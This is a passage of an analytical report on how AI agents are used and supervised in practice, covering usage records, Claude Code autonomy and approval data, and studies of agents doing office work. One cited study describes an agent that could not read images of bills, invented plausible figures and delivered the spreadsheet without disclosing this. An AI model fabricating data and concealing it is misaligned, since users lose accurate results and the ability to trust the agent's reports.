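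How much permission an agent should have depends on how often it makes mistakes and what they cost. Suppose an agent handles 95% of cases correctly, and a person can reliably catch its mistakes by checking each case for $5. If an uncaught mistake costs $20, the expected loss without a check is 0.05 × $20 = $1 per case, so checking isn't worth it. If an agent with the same accuracy makes payments, and sending one to the wrong account costs $2,000, the expected loss is $100 and someone should approve every payment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the five levels and recommends stricter controls at the higher ones.

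Benchmark runs mostly take place at the top level of autonomy, with nobody stepping in, so finding out how much permission users actually give agents requires records of use. The runs also reveal little about how well an agent works with a person, such as whether it asks before a risky action or repeatedly interrupts with questions it could have answered itself. An agent that can finish only half of its tasks alone might finish nearly all of them if it could ask one well-timed question, but an ordinary benchmark would still score it at 50%. Feng and colleagues propose evaluations in which a user works with the agent on the task.

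## How agents are used in practice

Usage records show what work people use AI for and how closely they supervise it, which benchmarks cannot measure. Most of the detailed records come from companies that sell the products, especially Anthropic. These records suggest that people use agents mostly for software work, let them run for short stretches and usually stay involved. They are a poor guide to what agents can do because they depend heavily on who uses which product.

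### Whose work appears in the records

The newest edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, released in June (Anthropic, 2026), matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and the occupations that usually perform them. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users and linked their answers to their sessions. For two job families, this makes it possible to compare who uses Claude with what they use it for. The job shares come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

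| Job family | Share of users surveyed | Share of Claude use | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | about 30% | about 30% | 3.4% |
| Management | 23% | 4% | 7.1% |

Managers make up almost a quarter of the users surveyed, but few sessions involve management. When a manager asks Claude to repair a spreadsheet formula, the session counts toward another job family. Many respondents named judgement and management as things AI can't do, which may be why managers use it for other work. The survey isn't representative even of office workers, since only 12% of respondents were women.

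Anthropic's January 2026 report found that people used Claude for more than 3,000 work tasks, about one in six of those listed in O*NET. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations. By February their share had fallen to 19%, according to The Decoder, and coding was still the largest use at 35%.

Communication is more prominent in Microsoft's data. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 200,000 US conversations with the Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024, separating what the user wanted to do from what the chatbot did. For example, someone who asks how to unjam a printer is maintaining equipment, while the chatbot is only explaining. In 40% of conversations, the user's activities and the chatbot's did not overlap at all. Users mostly wanted to learn or communicate something, and the chatbot mostly explained and taught. Computing, sales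 and office support were among the fields where AI seemed most applicable.

Benchmarks, by contrast, contain very little of what O*NET calls interacting with others. This conflicts with the Copilot records less than it seems to, because drafting an email counts as communicating, and a chatbot can do that without dealing with the recipient. Copilot also wasn't an agent in 2024, so its records don't show which long tasks people would delegate.

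### Why an unused task may still be within reach

A task can be missing from usage records even if AI can do it. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) mentions slow adoption, tasks too rare to show up, and people who use another company's product. For example, a lawyer who uses a specialised legal service may not appear in Claude's records.

One of Anthropic's measures also counts some use as zero. A task gets a positive value only if it has at least 100 observations, about 0.0025% of traffic, and if GPT-4 judged in a 2023 study that a language model, alone or with extra software, could halve the time the task takes. A task that GPT-4 rated as out of reach in 2023 therefore scores zero, however often people now use Claude for it. Only 7.6% of tasks get a positive value, less than half the share in the January count, and these filters probably account for much of the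 difference.

Microsoft's score for an occupation has a similar threshold. For each work activity in the occupation, Tomlinson and colleagues calculate

contribution = completion rate × scope × importance

Scope is the share of conversations in which the AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity that accounts for less than 0.05% of use adds nothing to the job's score. Suppose a job has two equally important activities. AI completes 80% of requests for the first, which has a scope of 50%, so that activity contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20. The second makes up 0.04% of use and contributes nothing, even if every request succeeded. This is a reasonable way to exclude stray conversations, but a low score can reflect either poor performance or little use.

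Computing and office work show how far actual use can differ from estimated ability. Anthropic compares use with GPT-4 ratings, which estimate that language models could help with 94% of tasks in computing and 90% in office and administrative support. Office support has about 3.5 times as many jobs, so if use followed the ratings and the number of workers, office tasks would make up more than three times as much of Claude's use as computing tasks. Computing already accounts for about 30% of use, so office tasks would need to account for more than 90%, and the two shares would total more than 100%. The ratings may overestimate how much models can help with office work, but access and habit could also explain the gap.

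Poor results can also go out of date. Data analysis was one of Copilot's weak points in 2024. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 48.1% of researchers' Claude Code sessions in a study released in November 2026. Although the users and products differ, the 2024 results were not a lasting limit.

Software ranks first in both usage records and benchmarks. This doesn't validate the benchmarks, because the same causes can skew both. Code is easy to test, which makes programming tasks convenient for benchmarks and also helps programmers trust an agent. Programmers were also early users of the products. Companies that tune their agents to coding benchmarks will attract more programmers, which makes the benchmarks look even more representative.

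Even a perfect match between benchmark tasks and current use would show only that the tasks resemble what people now do with agents, which is far from the mix of work in the economy. To validate a benchmark, researchers would have to show that agents with higher scores also do better when people use them for that kind of work.

### How long Claude Code runs before it stops

The most direct evidence on autonomy comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It uses records from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and from the API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. On the API, Anthropic sees individual tool calls, such as a search or a file edit, but can't reliably group them into sessions.

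Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Growing trust would produce this pattern, but Anthropic acknowledges that harder projects or improvements to the framework would too.

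Anthropic also contrasts these turns, which last about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with METR's estimated time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in one hour, not much more than 42 minutes, and many users would want better than even odds of success before leaving it alone. Models may well be capable of more autonomy than they get, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

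Records from Anthropic's own staff are somewhat better evidence, because they include a measure of success. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude did the grading, and few companies have employees who know the product as well as Anthropic's do.

More recent staff records suggest that agents spend much of their time waiting for people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents in interactive sessions were logging six hours for every hour employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that waiting for a person took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions.

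If one employee runs five sessions and attends to them in turn, the other four may be waiting for answers that would take seconds to give, so agents didn't necessarily need help with 80% of the work. But waiting still limits how much agents can get done, and this limit doesn't appear in a benchmark run with no person involved. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

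### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Experienced Claude Code users check fewer actions in advance but interrupt the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

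The two trends are compatible because users who approve commands automatically can't refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have to stop the agent partway. Anthropic interprets the trends as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Part of the trend may come from comparing different people. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

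Default settings also affect how cautious or trusting a user appears. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Hall (2026) reports in *PSA* that a more permissive "auto mode" became the default in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says the mode allows longer unattended work and catches more dangerous commands. A user who never changed the settings would therefore look more trusting now than in February.

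The agent also limits its own autonomy by asking questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). In most benchmark runs, nobody can choose between approaches or provide context and corrections, so the agent has to guess which approach the user would prefer.

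On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of small steps. The true figures are probably lower, since Claude classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. But a customer's staff may review the final result without Anthropic seeing that review.

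Nearly half of the API calls were for software, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Counting calls exaggerates software's lead, because a coding agent that makes 100 edits and test runs counts as much as 50 agents that each check a calendar and send one reminder.

All of these figures come from one company's products, and the evidence on approvals and interruptions comes almost entirely from programming. A programmer can let an agent change code and then check the result by running tests, while a lawyer may have to read the whole contract to check an agent's work. Claude Code's approval rates are therefore a poor guide to how lawyers would supervise an agent.

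### One prompt or thirteen rounds

The product people use affects how much they delegate. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic rated Claude's freedom to make decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat app and its office agent, Cowork. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. To produce a blog post, the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

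The difference was still 0.26 points among sessions using Claude's Sonnet models, so a stronger model in Claude Code doesn't fully explain it. This resembles the framework effects in benchmark experiments, but nobody assigned people to products at random. Someone who wants to discuss each paragraph will probably open a chat, while someone with a script for publishing posts will probably use Claude Code. The record shows how the two groups work, but it doesn't show how much a person would delegate after switching products.

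### Spreadsheets and logos made with code

Records of how agents do other kinds of work give some support to the view that programming benchmarks can stand in for that work. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave people and agents the same 16 tasks, such as checking attendance records, preparing slides and designing a logo. The tasks cover five skills: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers estimate that these skills are involved in 71.9% of the daily tasks in 287 occupations that use computers.

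Researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. They compared the freelancers' work with that of ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the OpenHands framework with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. A program grouped the actions into larger steps to make this comparison possible, much as in the autonomy estimates.

People and agents shared 83% of these broad steps, nearly always in the same order, but carried them out differently. People used programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while agents used code 93.8% of the time, even for slides and graphics. To design a company web page, OpenHands wrote HTML when it ran on Claude and used a Python drawing library when it ran on GPT-4o. At a finer level of detail, the agents' steps matched 34.9% of human steps that involved programming and 7.1% of those that didn't.

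An agent that makes a spreadsheet or a logo by writing code benefits from being good at coding. Wang, Shao and colleagues estimate that 82.5% of occupations require programming skills, although only 12.2% focus on engineering. The 82.5% figure is believable only if it includes occupations with work that a program could do, since most office workers never write programs.

The failures are a reason not to use programming benchmarks as a substitute. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percentage points below people's. One agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the file without mentioning this. The spreadsheet would be useless even if the code that created it had no errors. Other agents misread instructions or had trouble with Word and PowerPoint files. On the web page task, two of the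 three people also made versions for phones and tablets, while every agent made only a laptop version.

Agents therefore do much office and design work partly by programming, but a test of programming alone misses many of their failures. The study's setup may also have encouraged coding, because the environment included Python and a command line and OpenHands is mainly a coding framework. Because the study used 16 tasks and 2025 models, it is better evidence of how agents tend to work than of how often they fail today.

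On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time than people. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude. The agents' costs don't include the time someone would need to notice the invented bills.

Dividing work between a person and an agent can avoid some failures. In one data analysis task, Manus got stuck looking for the right files. After a person collected them, it finished correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than it took a person alone. The study also found that people who used AI for selected steps worked 24.3% faster, while those who relied on it for the whole task were 17.7% slower. The evidence for the slowdown is weak because it comes from only about three workflows. About a quarter of the 48 human workflows used AI, and three quarters of those used it for selected steps.

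### What workers want to hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025), the worker survey behind JobBench, measured preferences for automation rather than current use of agents. It covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. For 46.1% of the tasks, workers' average rating favored automation, most often because they wanted more time for more valuable work.

Workers who wanted an agent's help with a task usually still wanted some part in it themselves. The survey used a five-level scale, from an agent doing everything to a person being essential throughout. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common preference in 45.2% of occupations. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary. This may be partly because they are cautious about an unfamiliar tool, enjoy the work, or are responsible for mistakes.

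Just over half of the users in Anthropic's 2026 survey similarly wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their jobs, and over half wanted to collaborate with it on meaningful work. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. That could be because delegation had gone well for them, or because enthusiasts delegate more.

A benchmark in which the agent works alone suits tasks that people want to hand off entirely. The joint evaluations that Feng and colleagues propose would be more useful for work people want to share with an agent, especially if they also measured how much checking the person has to do.

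### What users, products and prices leave out

Usage records underrepresent people who had bad experiences. Someone who tries an agent on two contracts, finds errors in both and gives up will add two sessions to the data, while a satisfied programmer may add hundreds. Success rates in the records will therefore be higher than a new user should expect. Benchmarks count failures fully, but on tasks chosen by their developers rather than by users.

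Difficult tasks remain a problem in both usage records and benchmarks. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) quotes Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory as saying that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people bring. Usage records might understate how much performance drops on harder tasks, since people can learn to keep the hardest work for themselves.

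Different kinds of work are hard to compare across products because the mix of models differs. Opus models handle 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, so if programming sessions go better than office ones, the stronger model could be part of the reason. Benchmark leaderboards have a similar problem when a company runs its own models only in its own framework.

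Price affects which work people think is worth giving to an agent. In the June Economic Index, conversations about work from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about work from the lowest-paid third. For example, marketing managers earn roughly twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. The pattern has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens.

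A long $10 run may be worth paying for if it saves an engineer an afternoon, but not if it saves a clerk ten minutes. The clerk's task would then be rare in usage records even if the agent did it perfectly. Benchmark developers can pay for that run regardless of what the work is worth, but their budgets limit how many long tasks they include and how often they repeat them.
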